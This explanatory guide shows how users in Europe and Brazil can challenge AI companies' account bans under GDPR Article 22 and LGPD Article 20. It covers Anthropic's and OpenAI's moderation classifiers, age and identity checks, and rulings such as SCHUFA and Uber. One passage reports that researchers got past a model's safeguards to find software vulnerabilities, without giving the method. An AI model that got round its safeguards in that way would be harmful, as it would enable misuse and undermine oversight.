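# Challenging an AI company's refusal of access under the GDPR and Brazil's LGPD

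## The two laws and the rights they give

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Brazil's Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD) regulate how organisations use personal data, including to make decisions about people. The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Brazil enacted the LGPD in August 2018, and most of it took effect in September 2020. Neither law is specific to artificial intelligence or gives anyone a right to a chatbot account. An AI provider, meaning a company that offers an AI model or chatbot to users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, holds a good deal of personal data, including names, payment details, log-in locations and often the text of conversations. When it relies on this data to refuse, suspend or close a person's account (an access denial), the two laws regulate that use.

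The provisions closest to the problem are Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 20 of the LGPD. Both cover solely automated decisions, roughly those made without real human involvement. The article numbers are easy to confuse because the LGPD also has an Article 22, which concerns going to court.

Both laws also contain rights that apply whether or not a decision was automated. A person can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, obtain the data and have errors corrected. These rights apply even if an employee closed the account, so they are a safe place to start, but they are limited. In *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, a comparison of the Brazilian and European rules, Almada and Maranhão (2023) point out that a right to correction protects the accuracy of stored information, whereas a decision is an action, which can be lawful or appropriate but not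 true or false. A user who gets a wrong billing country corrected may have removed the cause of a ban and still be banned. To reverse the ban, the user needs a right to have the decision reviewed.

### Whom the laws bind outside their territory

The GDPR or the LGPD usually binds an AI company that refuses access to a user in Europe or Brazil, even if the company has its headquarters in the United States, as many of the best-known providers do.

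Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the law applies to an organisation in two main cases. The first is when an organisation with an establishment in the Union, such as an Irish subsidiary, processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever its servers are. The second, in Article 3(2), is when an organisation with no European establishment offers goods or services to people in the Union, even for free, or monitors their behaviour there. Prices in euros or a sign-up page in German suggest that a company is offering its service to people in Germany, but a website that can simply be opened there is not enough.

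Under Article 3 of the Presidência da República's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018, official compiled text), Brazil's law applies wherever the company has its headquarters and wherever the data are held, as long as the company processes the data in Brazil, offers goods or services to people in Brazil, processes the data of people located there, or collected the data while the person was in Brazil. In its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, found this scope "very similar" to the GDPR's.

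The two laws are worded differently, which could matter to someone whom a provider turns away at sign-up. Under the GDPR, a company that has no European establishment and does not sell its service in a given EU country might argue that it has offered nothing to people there. The user would then have to show that the company monitored their behaviour. Under the text of the LGPD, it is enough that the company processed the data of a person who was in Brazil.

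Both laws apply regardless of a person's citizenship, so a Brazilian living in Hamburg can rely on the GDPR and a German working from Recife can rely on the LGPD.

### Data subject, controller, profiling, supervisory authority

Both laws use a small vocabulary, and much of a dispute with an AI provider turns on it.

A data subject (*titular* in Brazil) is the living person whom personal data are about. A freelancer with an account in their own name has all the rights discussed here. A limited company that loses its account has none of them, because companies are not data subjects, but its employees keep their rights over data about themselves.

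The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, owes the data subject an answer. A provider that runs a classifier (a model that sorts inputs or accounts into categories, such as "violates the usage policy") over its customers' accounts and closes those flagged is the controller for that purpose, because it decided both why and how to process the data. When an employer buys access for its staff, the employer may be the controller for what they type, with the AI provider acting as a processor, a company that handles data on another's instructions. But a provider that closes an account for its own reasons is hard to describe as following instructions, so it may well be a controller for the ban. A user with a work account does best to write to both the employer and the provider.

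Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The examples in the GDPR's definition include a person's reliability, behaviour and location, and the definition easily covers a score for how likely an account holder is to be breaking the rules. The LGPD does not define profiling, but its Article 20 mentions decisions intended to define a person's "personal, professional, consumer and credit profile" (English version from lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*). Almada and Maranhão read that phrase as extending the right to review to the making of the profile, as well as to whatever a company later does with it. On their reading, a person could ask for review of a credit score even if a bank employee made the final decision on the loan. The same argument would apply to a risk score on an AI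 account.

A supervisory authority is a public body that enforces data-protection law. Every EU state has at least one, and Germany has a federal authority as well as state authorities, including one in Hamburg. Brazil has a single national authority, the ANPD. Older documents call it the *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*. A provisional measure made it an *Agência* in September 2025, with the same initials, and a 2026 law confirmed the change. The EDPB welcomed the change, partly because the ANPD now submits its budget directly to the planning ministry instead of through the Ministry of Justice.

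### GDPR Article 22 and LGPD Article 20 side by side

The table abridges the text of the laws. The information duties in the European column come from Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, which refer to Article 22.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | LGPD, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right | A solely automated decision with a legal effect or a similarly significant effect | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests |
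| Prohibited or only reviewable | Prohibited, unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed, but open to review afterwards |
| Right to information | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the decision's significance and expected consequences | On request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures |
| Right to review | Under the contract and consent exceptions, a right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision | A right to request review of the decision |
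| Must the reviewer be human? | Yes | No such requirement since a presidential veto in 2019 |
| Trade secrets | May limit what the company discloses, but do not justify withholding everything (recital 63) | The company may withhold information; the ANPD may then audit for discrimination |

For decisions that change no legal right, the GDPR requires a "similarly significant effect", meaning that they affect a person about as seriously as a change in legal rights would. The LGPD has no such threshold. Almada and Maranhão conclude that any legally recognised interest can support a Brazilian request, at least until the courts or the regulator narrow the right, while a European claimant has to show something on the scale of losing a job. The Brazilian test looks easy to meet for a person who pays for a service and earns money with it.

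A Brazilian user who qualifies for the LGPD's right to ask for review still gets less protection than the GDPR offers. The right assumes that the company was free to automate the decision, and it provides a check only afterwards. According to Almada and Maranhão, European courts and regulators tend to treat Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban with exceptions, so a company needs a justification before it automates a decision. Some European scholars read the article more like the Brazilian provision. On the prevailing view, though, the company in a case like Jonas's has to defend having automated the decision at all, while a user in Ana's position has to ask for a review.

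In an invented example, Ana in Recife and Jonas in Hamburg are freelance programmers who pay for the same AI service, each with an account in their own name. The provider is an American company that contracts with its European customers through an Irish subsidiary and with everyone else directly. On 2 March 2026 both lose their accounts. The notice cites "automated signals" and gives no specific reason.

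The GDPR applies to Jonas because the provider has an Irish subsidiary, and it would apply even without the subsidiary because the provider sells its service to people in Germany. The LGPD applies to Ana because the provider sells to people in Brazil, whether or not it has an office there. If her contract had been with the Irish company, she might have been able to invoke the GDPR as well, because its rule on European establishments depends on where the company is, not where the customer lives. Both are data subjects, and the provider is the controller of the data used to ban them (for Jonas, probably through its Irish subsidiary). Neither can tell from the notice whether software closed the account by itself or only flagged it for an employee.

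### The EU's adequacy decision for Brazil

Companies may send personal data from the EU to another country without further authorisation if the European Commission has found that country's protection adequate. Protection is adequate if it is "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, even if the rules are not identical. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026) made that finding for Brazil on 26 January 2026, five weeks before Ana lost her account. The decision concerns transfers, so it doesn't give Ana a new right against the provider or take any away from Jonas.

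The European Commission concluded that Article 20 of the LGPD governs automated decisions "in a way similar to Article 22" of the GDPR. It listed the right to request review, the duty to give information and the ANPD's power to audit, but did not discuss whether the reviewer must be a person. In November 2025 the EDPB had gone further, writing that Article 20 "in substance mirrors" Article 22. That is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that the two articles differ on the threshold, the prohibition and the human reviewer. Part of the explanation may be that the differences had little practical effect. The Commission noted that a company that makes automated decisions using data collected in the EU will typically deal with the person directly, and so fall under the GDPR anyway. Ana would be unwise to cite the adequacy decision as proof that Brazilian law guarantees her a human reviewer.

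The European Commission's reading of the LGPD may help her more on trade secrets. It interpreted the law's references to commercial and industrial secrecy as calling for careful disclosure, not as "a blanket ground for refusal". But the Commission based this partly on Brazil's Access to Information Law, which covers documents held by public bodies, and Brazilian courts do not have to follow a European institution's reading of Brazilian law. The EDPB asked the Commission to monitor how the secrecy limit affects people's access to information in practice.

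### Pending changes to the GDPR

The EU rules that apply to Jonas could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would rewrite Article 22, among other changes. An early compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal.

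The governments have since agreed on their negotiating position, White reported in October 2026 (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl (2026) expected it to do in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The amendments are therefore not yet law, and Jonas can rely on Article 22 as adopted in 2016.

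## How AI companies refuse or withdraw access

An AI company may close an account because of what the user typed, how old the user seems to be, the result of an identity check, where the user is, or what someone else in the same organisation did. It may also withdraw a model from all its customers at once. The reason determines which personal data the company used, and so what a refused user should ask to see. The reference to "automated signals" in the notice Ana and Jonas received could fit almost any of these cases.

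### From a flagged conversation to a ban notice

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company monitors conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as they happen, using several classifiers that each look for one kind of violation. The classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the job. Separate software converts each image a user uploads into a hash (a short digital fingerprint) and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material.

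A flag may affect only Claude's reply. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the answer, for example when a user seems to be producing spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops Claude from answering. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. It also says that its detection sometimes flags harmless content and sometimes misses harmful content. A user whose harmless content is repeatedly flagged could therefore face stricter filters.

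Before acting against the account itself, Anthropic looks at patterns of violations. Some harmful use, such as an automated influence operation, shows up only across many conversations, so the company uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyses the summaries. It also compares an account's activity with typical usage to spot signs such as a sudden spike, and checks its own data against outside reports of threats. A banned user may find nothing in their conversations that explains the ban, because the company acted on a summary or comparison they have never seen. Those records are probably personal data too, and worth naming in a request.

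Anthropic may then warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account. For customers who use the API, the interface through which other software connects to the model, warnings depend on whether violations across the whole API account reach certain thresholds.

A person may or may not review a case before Anthropic sends the ban notice. Anthropic describes "a combination of automated systems and human review" without specifying which bans a person checks. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that triggered automated actions, and staff who audited the systems and decided edge cases. A banned user can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

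OpenAI's process is broadly similar. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, hashes, reasoning models, blocklists and reports from other users as ways of finding violations. Staff "may review" what these methods find. When choosing a penalty, the company considers legal requirements, how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. On ChatGPT, OpenAI scans prompts, answers and uploads. It usually responds to violations with a warning or a blocked reply, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

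OpenAI also deactivates some accounts for reasons unrelated to what the user asked the chatbot. It closes accounts that people share improperly, and it may temporarily suspend an account that an intruder seems to have taken over. In the second case, the user has done nothing wrong, and the relevant data are records of somebody else's log-ins.

OpenAI says only that it "may" tell the user the details and reasons. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on the company's forum, a user reported losing an account on 9 July 2026. The user said the email referred to activity that OpenAI's policies did not permit, but did not identify the activity. OpenAI changed its appeal instructions at about that time. In May, on its page about transparency and content moderation, it told users to email an address or contact support. By the end of July, the Italian edition of the page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei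 contenuti* (2026), included an appeals form. It also included an extra route for users in Brazil to challenge actions that fall under Brazilian regulation. The page mentions Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents in describing this route, so Ana should not assume that it covers a request under the LGPD.

### The number of banned accounts

Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

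Anthropic published no reason for the jump with the figure. Its two 2025 reports describe enforcement of only the Usage Policy, while both 2026 reports add the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. A wider count might explain some of the rise in late 2025, but not the eightfold increase that followed, because the wording stayed the same.

The number of people affected is probably well below 11.4 million, because one person can open many accounts. Anthropic also does not say whether the total includes accounts caught by its defences against fraudulent sign-ups. If they are included, that would help explain why there were only 398,000 appeals.

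The total is worldwide, with no separate figure for the EU or Brazil. Anthropic also reports on its moderation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, but its overview, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), contains no ban count. The detailed data published with it cover only some features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, so they cannot be used to calculate the European share of the 2026 total.

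### Accounts that seem to belong to minors

Claude is for adults only, so adults wrongly judged to be under 18 can lose access. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts automatically, Gizmodo reported. By mid-April 2026, the company's help centre listed use by under-18s among the grounds for a ban, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic uses an outside company, Yoti, to check ages. SQ Magazine reported that Yoti offers several methods, including estimating the user's age from a selfie.

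OpenAI has published more about the signals it uses to estimate a user's age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gives as examples the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. Estimating age this way is profiling under the GDPR, and the estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager keeps their ChatGPT account, with limits on some features and on sensitive content. They can lift the limits by proving their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, with a selfie or an official document. The automatic deactivation of Claude accounts is much harsher, and the difference will matter when a user has to show how seriously a decision affected them. OpenAI is stricter in Italy, where customers have 60 days to complete an age check. If they miss the deadline, OpenAI disables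 their account until they complete it.

New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and pass the result to developers. Anthropic uses that information to block people from its mobile app. It cannot correct the store's records, so an adult whom Apple or Google has listed as a child has to ask that company to fix the error.

### Identity checks by Persona

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some Claude users to prove their identity through Persona. The user photographs a passport or other government document and may have to take a live selfie. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, reported that the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July also covers templates of a user's facial geometry. Both the GDPR and the LGPD give extra protection to biometric data that identify a person.

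Anthropic has described the purpose of the checks in different ways. In April a spokesperson said that they applied to a small number of cases of potentially fraudulent or abusive activity. In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, presented them as a benefit to users. According to SC Media, he said that the new policy concerned a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave their owners a way to appeal. The two statements are compatible, since a flagged user may well prefer an identity check to a ban. But Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, is broader than either. It says that users might see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". On that wording, a user who is not suspected of anything could have to produce a passport.

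A check may fail for trivial reasons, such as a blurred photo, an expired document or a technical fault. Anthropic allows several attempts and then directs the user to a form. A user can also pass the check and still lose the account. An early version of the help page listed four grounds for a ban after verification, including use by a minor and account creation from an unsupported location. A later version gives only violations of Anthropic's Usage Policy or terms as examples. A clearer photo may fix a failed check, but it won't help a user whom the company has correctly identified and then banned.

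Persona holds the document and the selfie. Anthropic calls itself the controller of the verification data and can open Persona's records, for example to review an appeal, so a request for those records should go to Anthropic. Anthropic has since extended the checks to organisations, which must supply a legal name, address and registration number. The person completing an organisation's check must also show their own ID.

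OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age as well, and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't.

### Unsupported locations and the Russian passport reports

Anthropic offers its products in a list of countries and regions, and it may ban accounts created elsewhere. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), this policy contains no restriction based on nationality or citizenship.

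Users' reports in October 2026 suggested that nationality might affect access in practice. Meduza, a Russian news outlet based abroad, collected complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram from people who said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport to Persona. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. This user used Claude for work and had paid for a subscription two days before the ban. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published Anthropic's letter, which cited the Usage Policy but no particular violation. Another reported that an appeal had failed.

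Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article on 29 October. The company has confirmed that it runs identity checks and restricts Claude by location, but it has not confirmed that it treats a Russian passport as a reason for a ban.

The complaints are stronger evidence that the bans followed the uploads than that the uploads caused them. Anthropic directs some of its checks at accounts it already suspects, so it might have banned some of these users anyway. Some people with Chinese passports also passed the check, although China is not on the list of supported countries either. But users in several countries reported bans within moments of the upload, as one would expect if the document itself triggered them.

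If the passport did trigger the bans, a correction request would not help, because the nationality on it is accurate. The company's mistake would be concluding that its holder lives in Russia.

### Holds on a whole organisation

A user can lose access at work without breaking any rules. Anthropic may pause an organisation because of "unusual activity" while a member's own account remains in good standing. When the member logs in, they see the hold and can click a button to request a review.

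In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later restored them, and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states as fact that automated safeguards made the mistake. But the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

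An employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, gave a similar report the same month in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 people at the company woke up to suspension emails, and the account administrators had received no warning either. The email contained a link for a personal appeal, so the employee first took it for an individual ban and searched their own recent activity for the cause. The employee learned that everyone had received one only after talking to colleagues.

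People in this position may learn little from requesting their own data, because the activity that led to the hold may be a colleague's, and the right of access does not extend to a colleague's data. They should at least ask whether the company acted against them or against the organisation.

### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers, three days after releasing them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to an export-control order. The US government had told the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic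 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's other models remained available.

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but disputed the danger, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

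The US government let a group of US organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also confirmed the change. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had asked OpenAI, too, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

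Data-protection law gives customers little help in challenging a withdrawal of this kind. Anthropic did not assess individual customers or use their nationality, so it is hard to identify a decision about a particular person. If the company had been able to sort its customers by nationality, it would have refused each German or Brazilian based on that person's own data, and those customers could have invoked their rights to information and review much more easily.

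At least one user linked their ban to the order. According to Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, Anthropic suspended a long-standing subscriber's account on 17 June over "suspicious signals" that pointed to a breach of its supported-country policy, and refunded the subscription. The subscriber had used Fable 5 for a couple of hours and could think of no other cause. Anthropic's statements don't support that theory, since it withdrew the model from everyone and announced no action against people who had used it. The subscriber asked for at least the date or category of the flagged activity. The data export was a small file with a name, phone number and time zone, but none of the conversations.

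The episode also had a lasting effect on users who kept their accounts. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When that happens, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

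## Checking whether a machine alone took the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 20 of the LGPD apply only to decisions based "solely" (*unicamente* in the Brazilian text) on automated processing. If an employee really decided to close an account, the user cannot contest the closure under either article and must rely on the general rights to see and correct personal data.

The word "solely" may also limit what a European user can find out. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that a person has a right to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticised that reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* and pointed out that the Austrian data-protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020, when it granted such a request even though the decision was not solely automated.

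### The test for real human involvement

The EU's data-protection regulators explained "solely" in guidelines last revised in February 2018. As Metikoš summarises them, the involvement of a person must be more than symbolic. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's results without influencing them. But if the employee treats a result as a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

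For a ban, authority means that the employee can leave a flagged account open. Access to the relevant data means seeing more than the flag, because an employee who sees only a risk score cannot tell whether a question about malware came from a criminal or from someone whose job is to remove malware. The conversation, or the summary of it that the company's software produced, might settle the matter.

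The number of bans makes it doubtful that a person considers every account for long. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included. However, many of those accounts may have belonged to a few operators, and one employee can close a whole batch after examining the pattern behind it. The figures therefore can't establish how a particular ban was decided, but they are a good reason to ask whether a person considered it.

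The human reviewer also has to be involved before the decision takes effect. Staff who write the rules, set a classifier's threshold or audit a sample of past bans do not take part in the decision about any one account. If software closes an account and an employee first looks at it when the user appeals, the closure was solely automated, even if the employee reviews the appeal carefully. That review may satisfy the separate right to human review.

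Regulators differ on whether software that only looks for exact matches makes solely automated decisions. In *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, the ICO, the British regulator, treats a classifier that removes everything above a certain confidence score as solely automated. It does not treat software that removes links found on a list of known child abuse pages as solely automated, because people decided in advance that those pages were illegal. This guidance is under review because of a change in UK law. By contrast, an article in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) classes a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision, even though people set the speed limit.

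The speeding example fits a ban better. A list of known images can be used to identify a file, but not to determine whether the account holder or an intruder uploaded it. In any case, the British guidance does not bind EU authorities.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Sometimes one company's software assesses a person and another company acts on the result. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in case C-634/21 (CJEU, 2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict, for example, how likely a person is to repay a loan, and supplies them to lenders.

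A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

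The CJEU held that a credit agency like SCHUFA takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" to consumers whose scores were too low.

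The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank would generally be unable to explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ could have asked both without learning why she had been refused.

The judgment depends heavily on how lenders used the score, which the court took from the Wiesbaden court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court did not set a percentage above which reliance on a score becomes strong. A lender that often approved people with poor scores after looking at their income and savings would be in a different position.

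### Age and identity results from an outside company

AI providers also act on other companies' assessments, such as Yoti's age checks and Persona's identity checks. If a provider closes an account after such a check, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that it matters how often the provider overrides the results. If 1,000 users fail a check and the provider closes 990 of their accounts, the result has much the same role as OQ's score, even if an employee clicked the button to close each account. The comparison would be weak if staff examined the evidence themselves and kept 300 of the accounts open.

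An age estimated from a selfie is the closest parallel to a credit score, because both are predictions about a person. Software that reads a date of birth from a passport makes no prediction, but if it then closes the account, that can still be a solely automated decision, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general, not only profiling. No EU court has yet ruled on either argument in a case about an AI provider's age or identity check.

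SCHUFA decided how to score people, and lenders did not know the details. But Anthropic accepts that it is the controller of Persona's verification data, and under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), companies that help with age and identity checks handle personal data on OpenAI's instructions. Neither provider can therefore easily answer that another company is responsible for the result. According to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks policy changes, Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 lists the result of a verification among the data the company collects, so a user can ask for that result by name.

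### The Uber and Ola rulings

In the SCHUFA case, nobody claimed that an employee had checked the score. Uber, however, claimed human involvement when drivers challenged it in Amsterdam, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about that claim.

A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, brought three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its members had to agree before an account was deactivated. The district court accepted this in 2021 as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

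The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to the AI Incident Database, the court reached this conclusion partly because staff had taken the decisions remotely, in an Uber office in Kraków, the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

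The district court had relied on Uber's explanation that two trained people had to agree, which is a better safeguard than many banned chatbot users are likely to get. That explanation failed on appeal because Uber could not show that the reviewers had made a real difference to these drivers' cases. An AI provider that describes its review process only in general terms could lose for the same reason.

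The other two cases concerned access to information. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case lists a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" among what the drivers asked about. The appeal court treated the calculation of fraud scores as automated decision-making, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. These scores closely resemble a score for how likely an AI user is to be breaking the rules. Metikoš notes that the court granted most of the drivers' requests but rejected one driver's.

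In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling in the drivers' favour and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros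 over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Uber says it will appeal. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also maintains that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation and that temporary suspensions over suspected fraud were generally brief, according to *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a blog post by the company Kaamel. The finding on permanent deactivations could therefore change on appeal.

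For users of AI services, the finding on temporary suspensions may matter more. The Dutch authority treated an automatic suspension as a decision in its own right, which helps a user answer a provider that locks an account "pending review" and argues that it has not decided anything yet. But the suspension stopped those drivers from earning money through Uber, and an AI user would have to show a comparable effect.

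### A ban notice that mentions a human review

Some ban notices mention human review. Meduza published the letter that Anthropic's security team sent to the user in Georgia who had lost access after uploading a Russian passport. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signals that violated its Usage Policy, that these were "reviewed by our team to confirm the system's findings", and that it had revoked access as a result.

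If this is accurate, somebody looked at the case before the ban. But the team reviewed "signals", which could mean the user's conversations or just a list of flags. The stated purpose was to confirm what the software had found, and nothing in the letter indicates that the reviewer looked for an innocent explanation or could have kept the account open. Anthropic could have written the same sentence after a careful review or a careless one, especially if it sends that sentence to everyone.

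Users said their bans came immediately after they uploaded the passport, which would have left a reviewer little time to consider it. But Anthropic may have reviewed the other signals days earlier and used the identity check as a last step. In that case, the user should ask whether a person considered the result of the check or software closed the account as soon as the result arrived.

Good evidence of a real review would be a log entry from before the ban showing that the reviewer opened the relevant conversations and recorded a reason. Evidence that reviewers regularly clear flagged accounts would also help the provider. A review looks nominal if the reviewer saw only a score, had only a few seconds for each case or had no power to reject the software's finding. A very low rate of cleared accounts also suggests nominal review, although it could mean that the software is accurate.

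The provider should have to prove all this. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU repeated that a controller must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Under the EU guidelines, companies assessing the risks of their data processing should record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. A provider with a real review process should therefore have a document describing it.

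The LGPD also requires companies to show that they comply. Under its Article 42, a Brazilian judge may shift the burden of proof to the company if the user's claim is plausible or if the evidence would be too hard for the user to obtain. Banned users often face this difficulty because the provider holds all the records.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

Anthropic denies making the kind of decision Article 22 covers. In the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, it states that it makes no decisions "based solely on automated processing or profiling" with a legal or similarly significant effect. The previous version, in force from 12 January, contained the same sentence. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded another update on 12 September, so a user should quote the version that applied on the date of the ban.

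The sentence could be true either because a person reviews every ban that seriously affects someone, or because Anthropic lets software ban people and considers losing a Claude account not serious enough to count. Anthropic's examples of a significant effect are harm to a person's finances and to their access to essential goods or services. ConductAtlas' *Automated Decision-Making Disclaimer*, a commentary on the clause, notes that the statement leaves some automated processing unaddressed, such as account monitoring.

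If software closes some accounts by itself, Anthropic's denial holds only if the effect on the user is minor. That would be hard to argue against someone who uses Claude to earn a living. A user can ask Anthropic which of the two explanations it relies on.

A Brazilian user can also argue that a ban could be a solely automated decision under Brazilian law even if Anthropic's denial is true. The denial covers only decisions that meet the European threshold, while the LGPD requires only that a decision affect the person's interests.

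OpenAI makes no comparable statement in its European policy, updated on 24 August 2026. It discloses that it monitors content, estimates users' ages and keeps information about accounts that break its rules. Its list of users' rights includes access, correction, deletion and objection, but not the right to contest an automated decision. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about any decisions under Article 22, so the omission suggests that OpenAI believes it takes none, unless the policy is incomplete.

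Users have their rights under Article 22 whether or not a privacy policy mentions them. If a ban was solely automated and serious enough to fall under Article 22, a policy that denies or omits such decisions could also breach the provider's duty to inform people. In the Uber case, the Dutch authority found breaches of both Article 22 and the duty to inform, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

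OpenAI is stricter with its own customers. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI restricts them from using its services to make automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people without appropriate human oversight.

### Withdrawals that assess no individual

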